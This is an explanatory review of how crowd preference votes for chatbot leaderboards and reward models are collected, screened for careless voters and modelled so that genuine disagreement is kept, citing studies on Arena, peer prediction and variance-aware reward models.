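In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles between two models. These votes favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does for length. The term for position corrects for the average effect of people who habitually click on the left, without Arena having to identify them.

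Not every leaderboard uses style control by default. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study the effect first.

### Should some prompts count more?

Zhao and colleagues say arbitrary votes become a problem when open-ended prompts that fail to separate models dominate a leaderboard. They suggest giving more weight to more informative prompts. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend prompts that better separate models, and say comparisons of the top models may be less meaningful on topics such as poetry and film recommendations.

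In the example with 60% evenly split prompts, an analyst who could identify and ignore those prompts would need about 30 votes on the clear ones, which means collecting about 75 votes in total instead of 190.

The idea has been part of Arena's research since at least 2024. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a method for building a benchmark from Arena prompts, and one of its main goals is to separate models. Arena's leaderboard also has separate rankings for different kinds of prompt. The "hard" category contains about a third of all prompts, the expert category contains 5.5%, and eight others cover occupational fields such as law and medicine. The default view is still "Overall", according to Arena's help pages. LMArena also developed Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which it says produces a ranking for one specific prompt.

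It is risky to choose prompts only by how well they separate models. A prompt can separate models sharply because some refuse it or because voters reward longer answers, and neither shows which model is more capable. Lee and colleagues assessed prompts by how well the results on each one matched the overall results, and found many weak ones among prompts taken at random from Twitter and film dialogue. But a prompt on which a low-ranked model is better would also do badly on this test. Removing such prompts would be a form of agreement filtering, with the same bias toward whatever most prompts reward.

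### One order for different users

A ranking can order models correctly by average popularity and still be a poor guide for many readers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two imaginary populations that choose among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second has ten equally large groups with more varied tastes. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same ranking.

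If each person tries the top three models, *a*, *b* and *c*, everyone in the second population will try their favorite, but 40% of people in the first will try only the three models they like least.

Real votes differ between groups. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings for different languages and found that Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 in votes from Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They conclude that much of the apparent noise in Arena's votes comes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

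That conclusion is plausible but hard to establish from their data. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, and they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 52 models and 50 votes, a ranking can fit very well by luck. Grouping votes at random did produce weaker patterns than grouping them by language, which suggests that language has some real effect. But a model may rank low among Arabic speakers because it writes poor Arabic, a difference in quality that those speakers might all agree on. The data also do not identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could not separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

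## How can careless voters be found without measuring agreement?

A careless vote on an evenly contested pair looks exactly like a sincere one, so an analyst needs other information to tell them apart. The analyst can add questions with known answers, show a pair twice, record how people behave while voting, or ask voters for more than a vote. All of these methods have drawbacks, and with several of them the analyst can still mistake an unusual or undecided voter for a careless one.

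### Questions with a known answer

The most direct check is to mix some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum, among the open-ended ones. A voter who repeatedly prefers the incorrect answers is probably not reading the responses, whatever their tastes.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for such checks. The answer must be clear, because a pair that splits people evenly can't show whether someone chose thoughtfully. The check must also look like an ordinary pair, or people will pay attention only to the checks. To find candidates, they run a reward model over the pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the existing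 label more than 90% of the time.

But a pair may have no correct answer even when a reward model is confident about it. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model gave contested pairs nearly as large a margin as agreed ones. If a model is confident only because most people like detail, the check will mark careful voters who like brevity as careless. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could screen the candidate pairs, which seems essential for open-ended prompts.

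They tested the idea on 90 people, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs and earned a bonus for getting two hidden checks right. For half the participants, the checks looked like any other pair. For the other half, the same two pairs included an instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one |
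|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

In both groups, people who passed did better on the other seven pairs. The gap was about four percentage points wider with ordinary-looking checks, but with so few people and pairs, the standard error on that difference is at least five points. One of the added instructions told people to select a response full of advice on humiliating an ex-partner. Someone who overlooked the instruction and chose the safer response, as the task required, would have failed.

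Two checks are too few, since a random clicker passes both a quarter of the time. The table shows how more checks help, assuming attentive people get 95% of them right.

| Voter | Gets at least 8 of 10 right | Gets at least 42 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 99% | 99.9% |
| Attentive half the time | 45% | 4% |
| Clicks at random | 5% | under 0.1% |

Ten checks expose most random clickers, but catching people whose attention comes and goes takes several times as many. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. They also show mathematically that extra checks help less when annotators adjust their effort in response, because a more precise test lets them safely reduce their effort until they only just pass.

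People who pass a check for carelessness can still disagree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, asked 86 people whether various questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. They excluded six who failed a control question, but Krippendorff's alpha among the other 80 was still only 0.21. A single control question with three options lets through a third of people who click at random, but they are unlikely to have caused most of the disagreement.

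*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that testing annotators against gold-standard labels makes sense when they stand in for a chatbot's designers, but not when their votes are meant to represent a population. This is a good objection to gold labels on matters of taste. It is a weaker objection to arithmetic checks, provided the analyst uses them only to measure attention.

Known-answer checks are easy to add to paid annotation but hard to add to a site like Arena, where visitors bring their own prompts and may leave if given extra work. Arena could instead look at how visitors vote when their own prompts have checkable answers, though many visitors may never submit one.

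### Showing the same pair twice

Repeated pairs need no correct answer, because they compare each voter only with herself. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes them as a replacement for expert checks, which work poorly when most pairs are close. On three of the four preference datasets it examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 votes from an annotator to judge her reliably. A company that can afford that much expert time might as well have the experts annotate the data themselves.

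The paper's model has two parameters. An annotator pays attention to a share η of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. On a repeated pair, an attentive annotator gives a random answer with probability δ and otherwise repeats her choice. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

| Voter | η | δ | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attentive, firm preferences | 1 | 0 | 100% |
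| Attentive to 36% of pairs, firm preferences | 0.36 | 0 | 68% |
| Always attentive, weak preferences | 1 | 0.64 | 68% |
| Clicks at random | 0 | any | 50% |

The middle two rows show how sincere people can fail a repeat test. Only the product η(1 − δ) affects the result, so the test can't distinguish someone who ignores most pairs from someone who reads every pair but often has little preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that δ is small for committed annotators. But when ChatGPT users rejudged answers to their own questions after three days, they repeated 68% of their choices, which would make δ as high as 0.64 if all of them were attentive.

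Repeats work clearly better than agreement when people hold firm but different tastes. Someone who always prefers brevity passes a repeat test even if nobody else shares her taste. When everyone is unsure, repeats are no better than agreement. It would take thousands of repeated pairs to distinguish a voter who leans 60–40 from one who clicks at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists even among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explain almost none of it, so recruiting different people would not avoid the problem. They recommend down-weighting answers that reflect no preference, but keeping those that reflect a weak one. They consider it an open question whether filtering on inconsistency produces better reward models.

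Repeats also use up votes that could have gone to new pairs, and the two showings must be far enough apart for people to forget their first answer. The site should reverse the order of the responses the second time, so that anyone who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves. Changing the order will not catch someone who always picks the longer response without reading it.

### Patterns and speed

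Always voting for the same side is the easiest careless habit to detect. If a site shuffles the responses, a sincere voter should choose the left one about half the time, whatever her tastes. Her chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row is 1 in 512. With thousands of voters, a few sincere ones will do this by luck, so a site should wait for a longer run before acting.

Other patterns are ambiguous. The known spammers in the two datasets used to test agreement filters tended to repeat one answer, but on a preference task, a person who always chooses the shorter response may like short responses. Looking for patterns also won't catch people who click at random, because they leave none.

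Voting speed can reveal some of those clickers. The two necklace answers contain 409 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who votes after five seconds has not read both. That person may still have voted sincerely, because a voter who wants a quick answer can reject a long numbered list at a glance, and one sentence is enough to recognize a refusal. A slow vote is weak evidence that someone read carefully, since people leave browser tabs open. Timing is therefore more convincing as evidence of a voter's habits across many votes than as a reason to drop a single vote.

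Platforms can also look for automated voting. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested Arena's defenses, which then included two commercial bot detectors and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. Their program submitted 100 prompts and voted successfully, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the data.

### Comparing whole rankings

One proposal is to compare each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings. This still measures agreement, but over many prompts, so differences of opinion about single responses can cancel out.

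Zhao and colleagues, who made the proposal, don't say how many votes per user it would take, but we can estimate it. Building a separate ranking for each user would take far more votes than necessary, since 64 models form 2,016 pairs. A method that needs fewer votes is to count how often a user votes for the model that ranks higher on the public leaderboard. Someone who clicks at random does so half the time. If sincere users do so 60% of the time, which corresponds to an average gap of 70 Elo points, about 200 votes per user are enough to tell the two apart with 5% significance and 80% power. The number falls to about 30 if sincere users pick the higher-ranked model 75% of the time, and rises to about 800 if they do so 55% of the time, as they might when the models are closely matched.

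These numbers are far lower than the 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a clicker from agreement on single pairs when opinion splits 60–40, because thousands of other votes have already established the ranking. Most visitors still cast far fewer votes than this, with an average of 2.7 each by January 2024. *am-ELO* required at least 50 votes, which would be enough only if sincere users backed the higher-ranked model about 70% of the time.

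A filter for carelessness should flag users who vote with the ranking about 50% of the time, but not those who do so much less often. Someone who votes against the ranking 70% of the time consistently prefers low-ranked models, so they are clearly not clicking at random. Some of these users may be trying to manipulate the ranking, which calls for a different investigation.

### Asking for reasons

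A written reason can show that a voter has read the responses, even though people also defend choices they did not make. A voter who praises a detail found in only one response almost certainly looked at that response. Zhao and colleagues think asking for reasons might also make apathetic visitors think harder or abstain, and would help a platform filter out poor votes.

Asking voters to explain their choices doesn't reliably identify the careless ones. A careless voter can have a language model write a specific, plausible reason in seconds, and many people can tell which of two stories they enjoyed more without being able to explain why. Paid annotators can write a sentence or two per pair, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference, but many visitors to a free site would probably stop voting if asked to do the same.

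### A separate truth for each group

NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, still relies on agreement, but only among people who can be expected to agree. In the model, each group has its own true label for each item, and whether an annotator is spamming is random, as in MACE. Annotators give their own group's label for an item unless they are spamming, in which case they choose a label without regard to it.

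Suppose three younger people choose the short necklace answer and two older people choose the long one. Under MACE, this disagreement must mean that somebody was spamming, but NUTMEG allows for the two age groups having different tastes and all five people paying attention.

In the simulations with 150 annotators split 80–20, each of the 500 items received five annotations, and the average spamming rate ranged from 0% to 25%. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

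The minority's opinions were harder to recover. With five annotators drawn at random from this pool, about a third of items have no minority annotator. NUTMEG fills these gaps using other items on which the majority gave the same label. With five annotations per item, it recovered the minority's opinions with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but it fell short of that even with 15 annotations when the minority made up 10%. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG also overestimated how often they did, so it can mistake some spam for a difference of opinion.

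The simulation was a favorable test because the artificial annotators matched NUTMEG's assumptions exactly. Everyone in a group held the same opinion on every item, and NUTMEG was given each annotator's group. Real tastes don't divide so neatly by group. If voters differ mainly in whether they like detail or brevity, sorting them by age or gender may leave both tastes in every group. NUTMEG will then rate voters with the less common taste in each group as less competent.

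Its results on real data fit this concern. Ivey and colleagues used it to clean ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on the cleaned politeness labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on MACE's labels or on the raw ones. On offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, which they think is because the groups didn't differ systematically.

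An analyst could instead group annotators by how they vote, an option Ivey and colleagues mention but did not test. The results would depend heavily on the number of groups. With too few, sincere voters with minority preferences look careless. If every voter forms a group of one, each vote can be treated as correct for its group, so no careless voters can be found.

### Asking voters to predict other votes

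Economists use peer prediction to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. It pays or scores people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each voter says which response they prefer and predicts what share of other people will prefer each one. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains that an answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more people choose it than people predicted on average.

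This rewards honesty because people tend to think that others share their tastes. Suppose voters who prefer the long necklace answer expect 70% of people to prefer it, while voters who prefer the short answer expect an even split. Each voter also knows that the other group predicts differently.

| Voter's real preference | Share she expects to choose it | Average prediction she expects for it | Expected gain from an honest vote |
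|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 70% | 64% | +6 points |
| Short answer | 50% | 40% | +10 points |

The 64% is the average prediction that a voter expects if she thinks 70% of people will predict 70% for the long answer and the other 30% will predict 50%. Both kinds of voter expect their own favorite to get a larger share of the votes than predicted, even the one who thinks she may be in the minority, and both expect to lose the same number of points by voting for the other response. Prelec's full formula uses logarithms and a separate score for accurate predictions, but the incentive is the same.

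The truth serum gives voters a reason to be honest, but a score on one question is poor evidence of carelessness. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, the average prediction for it will be 62%. Everyone who honestly chose it loses 2 points, and everyone who chose the short answer gains 2. Honest voters score higher only over many questions. If the expectations in the table are right on average, they gain about 7.5 points per question, while random clickers gain nothing.

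*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) uses the same comparison to find correct answers, and treats the surprisingly common answer as true even if a minority chose it. This can work for questions of fact, but on a matter of taste, a surprisingly common answer only shows that people underestimated how common that preference was.

The method, as modelled in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), assumes that all voters start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and that their beliefs differ afterwards only because each voter learns her own preference. If everybody already knows that 80% of people like detail, predictions will match the votes and nobody will earn a reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that voters can settle on dishonest strategies that score at least as well as honesty.

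Voters' predictions of how others will vote can help with the hardest case for an agreement filter, an even split. Chen, Kong and Lu (2021), in *Equal Affection or Random Selection*, point out that a 50–50 result may come from people who care about the question or from people who don't understand it. If they care, those who chose A should predict more support for A than those who chose B do. If they choose at random, their predictions should be unrelated to their choices. The measure applies to a whole group, so it can't identify which individuals chose at random. It also relies on people's preferences affecting their predictions, so a group of attentive people who find two responses equally good could look the same as a group choosing at random.

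### Peer prediction without extra questions

Other versions of peer prediction use only the votes. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay people according to how many pairs of items they rank in the same order as their peers. They prove that honesty is the best strategy if a person's honest comparison of two items is more likely than not to match a peer's, whatever she privately thinks of them.

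Differences of taste can break this condition. A voter who likes brevity and knows that 80% of people like detail would match her peers 20% of the time if she voted honestly and 80% if she lied. The researchers also tried their method on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Honest rankings generally earned more than random ones, but less consistently than the theory predicts when its assumptions hold. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) scores a vote using other people's votes on related pairs. It assumes that preferences are largely transitive, meaning that people who prefer A to B and B to C tend to prefer A to C.

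In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested peer prediction on preferences between chatbot responses. They were especially concerned about workers who copy answers from a language model. These workers agree with each other, and often with honest people, so they can look reliable when judged by agreement alone.

Their method first asks a language model to judge every pair. It then scores each worker in three steps:

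1. Pick a pair the worker judged, and award a point if a randomly chosen peer gave a matching answer on it.
2. Pick another pair on which the language model gave the same verdict, and subtract a point if the worker's answer on the original pair matches the peer's answer on this one.
3. Repeat for many pairs and average the results.

A worker who copies the model gives the same answer to every pair in such a set, so that answer matches a peer's vote on a different pair about as often as on the same pair, and the points cancel out. The same happens to someone who clicks at random. Workers earn a positive score only if their votes have something in common with other people's votes beyond what the model could have supplied.

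The test used 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Zhang and colleagues replaced some annotators with three kinds of simulated cheater. One kind copied GPT-4, another clicked at random, and the third gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the workforce. The table shows the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing would give 0.50.

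| Method | Average over all mixtures | Worst tenth of mixtures, at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Peer prediction without the language model | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction with the language model | 0.85 | 0.77 |

This is the most relevant evidence that a method can find careless voters in preference data, and the improvement over plain agreement is large. But the conditions helped, because the cheaters were simulated and, in the case the table covers, copied the same model that the researchers used for scoring. Dawid and Skene's model often did better when all the cheaters clicked at random or repeated the common answer. Some original annotators also scored below the average cheater, though a few of them may have been careless.

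The method also shares a weakness with agreement filters, because it still gives higher scores to votes that resemble other people's. A sincere voter whose choices are unrelated to anyone else's will score about zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. A careful voter whose tastes happen to match the language model's on every pair will also score about zero, because her votes look exactly like copies of the model's.

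## How can preferences be collected and modelled so that disagreement is kept?

Preference data often lack the reasons people disagree because nobody asked the annotators for them. In a forced choice, someone who likes both necklace answers and someone who dislikes both must each pick one, and their votes will look the same. The table shows what four people might record under four ways of asking.

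| Person's view | Forced choice | Choice with ties | Scores from 1 to 5 | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both equally | Either | Tie | 4 and 4 | Both |
| Dislikes both equally | Either | Tie | 2 and 2 | Neither |
| Likes both, prefers the long one | Long | Long | 5 and 4 | Both |
| Likes only the long one | Long | Long | 5 and 2 | Long |

Scores preserve the most detail, but people use scales differently, as the three psychiatrists did. People also differ in what they count as acceptable, and marking responses as acceptable doesn't show which of them a person prefers.

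### Scores or comparisons?

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each pair. Both annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two responses directly. In the comparisons, they could choose neither response or say that one was a little or much better. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that annotators could interpret it for themselves.

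| Agreement between two annotators | Separate scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| No opposite preferences | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For the last three rows, Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a preference from each annotator's two scores. Neither format has a clear advantage.

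They also checked whether each person's scores matched their comparisons. The two formats gave the same preference 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time. That 60% is barely higher than the agreement between two different people in direct comparisons (59%), although kappa was somewhat higher for the same person across formats, at 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But nobody repeated a judgement in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, like that of the ChatGPT users who rejudged their own pairs.

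Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where identical sets would have an overlap of 1 and unrelated sets about 0.11. With only two annotators per item, a single odd rating can make an item look ambiguous, so some of the mismatch is probably chance. Still, a developer who drops ambiguous items may get a different dataset depending on which format the annotators used.

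### When one person accepts several answers

People may disagree with each other, and one person may also consider several ratings correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this second problem "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They recommend asking each person for a *response set*, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply.

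Their framework describes how response sets turn into forced choices. For the necklace answers, it gives

share voting for the long answer = share who accept only the long answer + *f* × share who accept both

where *f* is the chance that someone who accepts both will vote for the long one. Two very different populations can produce the same result if *f* is one half:

| Population | Accept only the long answer | Accept only the short answer | Accept both | Vote for the long answer |
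|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Flexible | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The short answer would disappoint 60% of people in the divided population but only 20% in the flexible one. An analyst can't tell the two populations apart by collecting more forced votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, an analyst can recover the response sets from single choices only if annotators have a separate option for every possible set. For comparisons, that means adding a tie option and telling annotators to use it whenever either response would be a reasonable choice.

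The format can also change which language model looks like the best substitute for human judges. In their published abstract, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that a judge chosen by forced-choice agreement can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets. On one task, rating whether comments were toxic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when they compared response sets.

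A forced-choice comparison can rank judges wrongly because people and models may settle borderline cases differently. A person and a model may both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable ratings for a comment, yet give different answers when they must choose one. A moderation team that wants to hide every comment many people could reasonably call toxic needs to know when both ratings are reasonable.

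However, the researchers did not collect response sets from people. They had only people's forced choices, so they assumed a range of values for the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge if that chance was zero, and Mistral Small was best if it was at least 30%. The chance for the models ranged from 4% to 44%, so 30% is plausible for people, but the experiment shows only that the ranking could reverse. The estimated amount of toxic content was even more sensitive to the assumption, doubling when the assumed chance rose from zero to 5%.

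Response sets may take annotators more effort, and many existing datasets contain only forced choices. For those datasets, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small sample and using it to estimate how people resolve borderline cases. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

### A test with acceptability ratings

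In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which responses they would accept. They used a language model to turn topics from Malaysian online discussions into prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three models each wrote a response, and three participants marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. After filtering, the data covered 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

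On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the three responses. Chua and colleagues call this "hidden consensus", because a procedure that keeps only the most popular response would discard another that most people also accepted. They argue that several responses can be valid from different cultural or historical perspectives. For example, someone might date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

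But the 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If each rating independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, a majority of three would accept any given response about 72% of the time. At least two of the three responses would then win a majority on about 80% of prompts. When acceptance had to be unanimous, 21.5% of prompts had at least two accepted responses, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

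The result therefore shows that participants accepted most responses, but not that they agreed about which ones were acceptable. Individual participants accepted more than one response on 225 of 321 occasions (70%), which is stronger evidence against forced choices. Some also gave different reasons for accepting different responses. For example, on the use of Malay in a private company, one response was accepted for its practical advice and another for explaining the tension between national identity and workplace norms. Including a few deliberately poor responses would show how readily participants reject bad ones.

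Chua and colleagues also argue that picking one winner per prompt distorts the overall result. Response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, even though B had the most acceptances in total. But responses tied for first place on 44 prompts. If all three responses were equally acceptable and the software gave every tie to the response listed first, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19. Most of A's apparent lead could therefore come from the listing order.

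### Narrower questions

Researchers can also replace "which is better?" with questions about separate criteria, which can show what a disagreement is about. If two annotators agree that both necklace answers are accurate and differ only on length, a developer learns more than from one vote for each answer. Separate criteria don't guarantee agreement, however. The four students in Zhao and colleagues' study barely agreed when they rated responses by dimension.

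Telling annotators who is asking, and why, should help when a prompt is underspecified, as in about a fifth of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Annotators who know the user wants to practice database commands can easily choose between two ways of pretending to be a PostgreSQL server. But if the researchers say the necklace shopper is in a hurry, they have largely chosen the short answer themselves, and other shoppers may have more time. Annotators may also misjudge what someone unlike them wants, as the students found when they rated responses for imaginary programmers.

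A better design would show annotators the same two responses under several stated purposes. If annotators agree once they know the purpose, the original disagreement came from missing context. If they still split, they probably have different tastes, or see little difference between the responses. Xu and Jurgens similarly observe that a text can be clear under one version of a task and ambiguous under another.

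### Soft labels

After collecting several votes per pair, developers need a way to train on them without reducing each pair to a single winner. The simplest is a soft label, which is the share of annotators who preferred a response. If three of five people choose A, the soft label for A is 0.6, while the majority label is 1. During training, the reward model tries to minimize

loss = −*c* log *p* − (1 − *c*) log(1 − *p*)

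where *c* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability that A wins. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is smallest when *p* is also 0.6. With a majority label of 1, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so the model is rewarded for being certain about a pair that split people 3–2.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref with each kind of label. Soft labels raised accuracy from 57.1% to 59.3% on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, and made the predicted probabilities more accurate. On RewardBench, which has clearer answers, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%.

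Soft labels from a few votes are also imprecise. If 60% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous about 16% of the time, which gives a soft label of 0 or 1. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels still can't distinguish indifference from sharp disagreement.

### A reward with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a range of rewards instead of a single score. Their model predicts a mean, *μ*, for how much people like a response on average, and a standard deviation, *σ*, for how much their opinions vary. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as a bell curve:

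r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is the mean of the difference, and the rest is its variance. The correlation, *ρ*, accounts for the tendency of people who like one response to also like a similar one. During training, the researchers based *ρ* on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The model then converts the difference into a vote. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The table shows the model's predictions for two responses with equal means and no correlation.

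| *σ* of each response | Tie | Slight preference for either | Significant preference for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 29% |

Bradley-Terry would predict an even split in both rows, but the mean-and-variance model can distinguish the first, where people are nearly indifferent, from the second, where they are sharply divided.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model to match the distribution of annotators' votes and tested it the same way as their standard reward models. "Detection" in the table is the chance that the model ranks a sharply contested pair as more divisive than one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

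| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The new method detected contested pairs better than Bradley-Terry without losing accuracy, but its score of 0.615 is still modest. A method with that score might catch a third of the sharply contested pairs while wrongly flagging a fifth of the rest. Since 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply contested, only about one in six flags would then be correct.

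Some of the improvement may come from the more detailed votes rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues' method learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response. The earlier mean-and-variance method ignored both and did worse on both measures, but it also treated the two rewards as independent, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the extra information. Even so, asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response takes little extra effort and gives a model a direct way to distinguish indifference from sharp disagreement.

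### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Fang and colleagues prove that simple win-or-lose votes leave part of a mean-and-variance model undetermined. If the two rewards are independent, the model predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the prediction unchanged, because only the difference between means matters. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the number cancels out. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give A a 76% chance of winning, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. No number of votes can show which description is right.

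The variances still show which responses to a prompt are the most divisive, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change their order. Comparing variances between prompts is harder because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ from one prompt to the next. We then couldn't tell from simple votes whether the necklace question divides people more than a question about walkable cities. Zhang and colleagues' model largely avoids this problem because its fixed cutoffs for ties and significant preferences set the scale.

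Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two *anchor* labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 98% of judgments place a response above the low threshold and 2% place it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2. Two shares are enough to calculate the two unknowns:

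σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two shares.

When Fang and colleagues added anchors to a model trained on MultiPref, it reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. The results were less consistent on the human preferences in PPE-P, where the anchored models trained on MultiPref did not beat Bradley-Terry with soft labels.

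These gains are weak evidence that the method measures human disagreement. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from LLM judges, not from people. They gave the anchored models information about quality that the other models lacked, which could have raised accuracy by itself. A single automated score per response also doesn't directly show how much people's opinions of that response vary. The same mathematics would work with labels from several people per response, which would be a better test.

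### Groups and individuals

Variance measures how much people disagree but doesn't show who prefers what. Xu and Jurgens describe two ways to predict individual annotators' labels. One uses a shared network to process the text, with a separate output for each annotator. The other represents both the annotator and the text as embeddings and combines them. The second method works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labeled only a few items.

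Some models also use demographic information. In *jury learning*, for example, a developer chooses the composition of an imaginary jury and the model predicts how each member would vote, which makes it explicit whose opinions count. But the approach depends on how well group membership predicts opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which race, gender and political views were associated with judgments of toxic language, and others in which adding demographic information hardly helped. Most of the research they review concerns tasks such as labeling toxicity rather than preferences between chatbot responses.

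If tastes vary mostly within groups, a model of individuals should do better than a model of groups, but it needs votes from each person. A new user hasn't voted yet, so the model must start from what people in general prefer. The model also can't predict a choice that a person might reverse next week.

### A product must still give one answer

Collecting and modelling disagreement may not settle what a chatbot should do, since it usually has to give one answer. This is a minor problem when most people would accept any of several responses, because the chatbot can give any of them. It is more serious when each response would leave some people dissatisfied.

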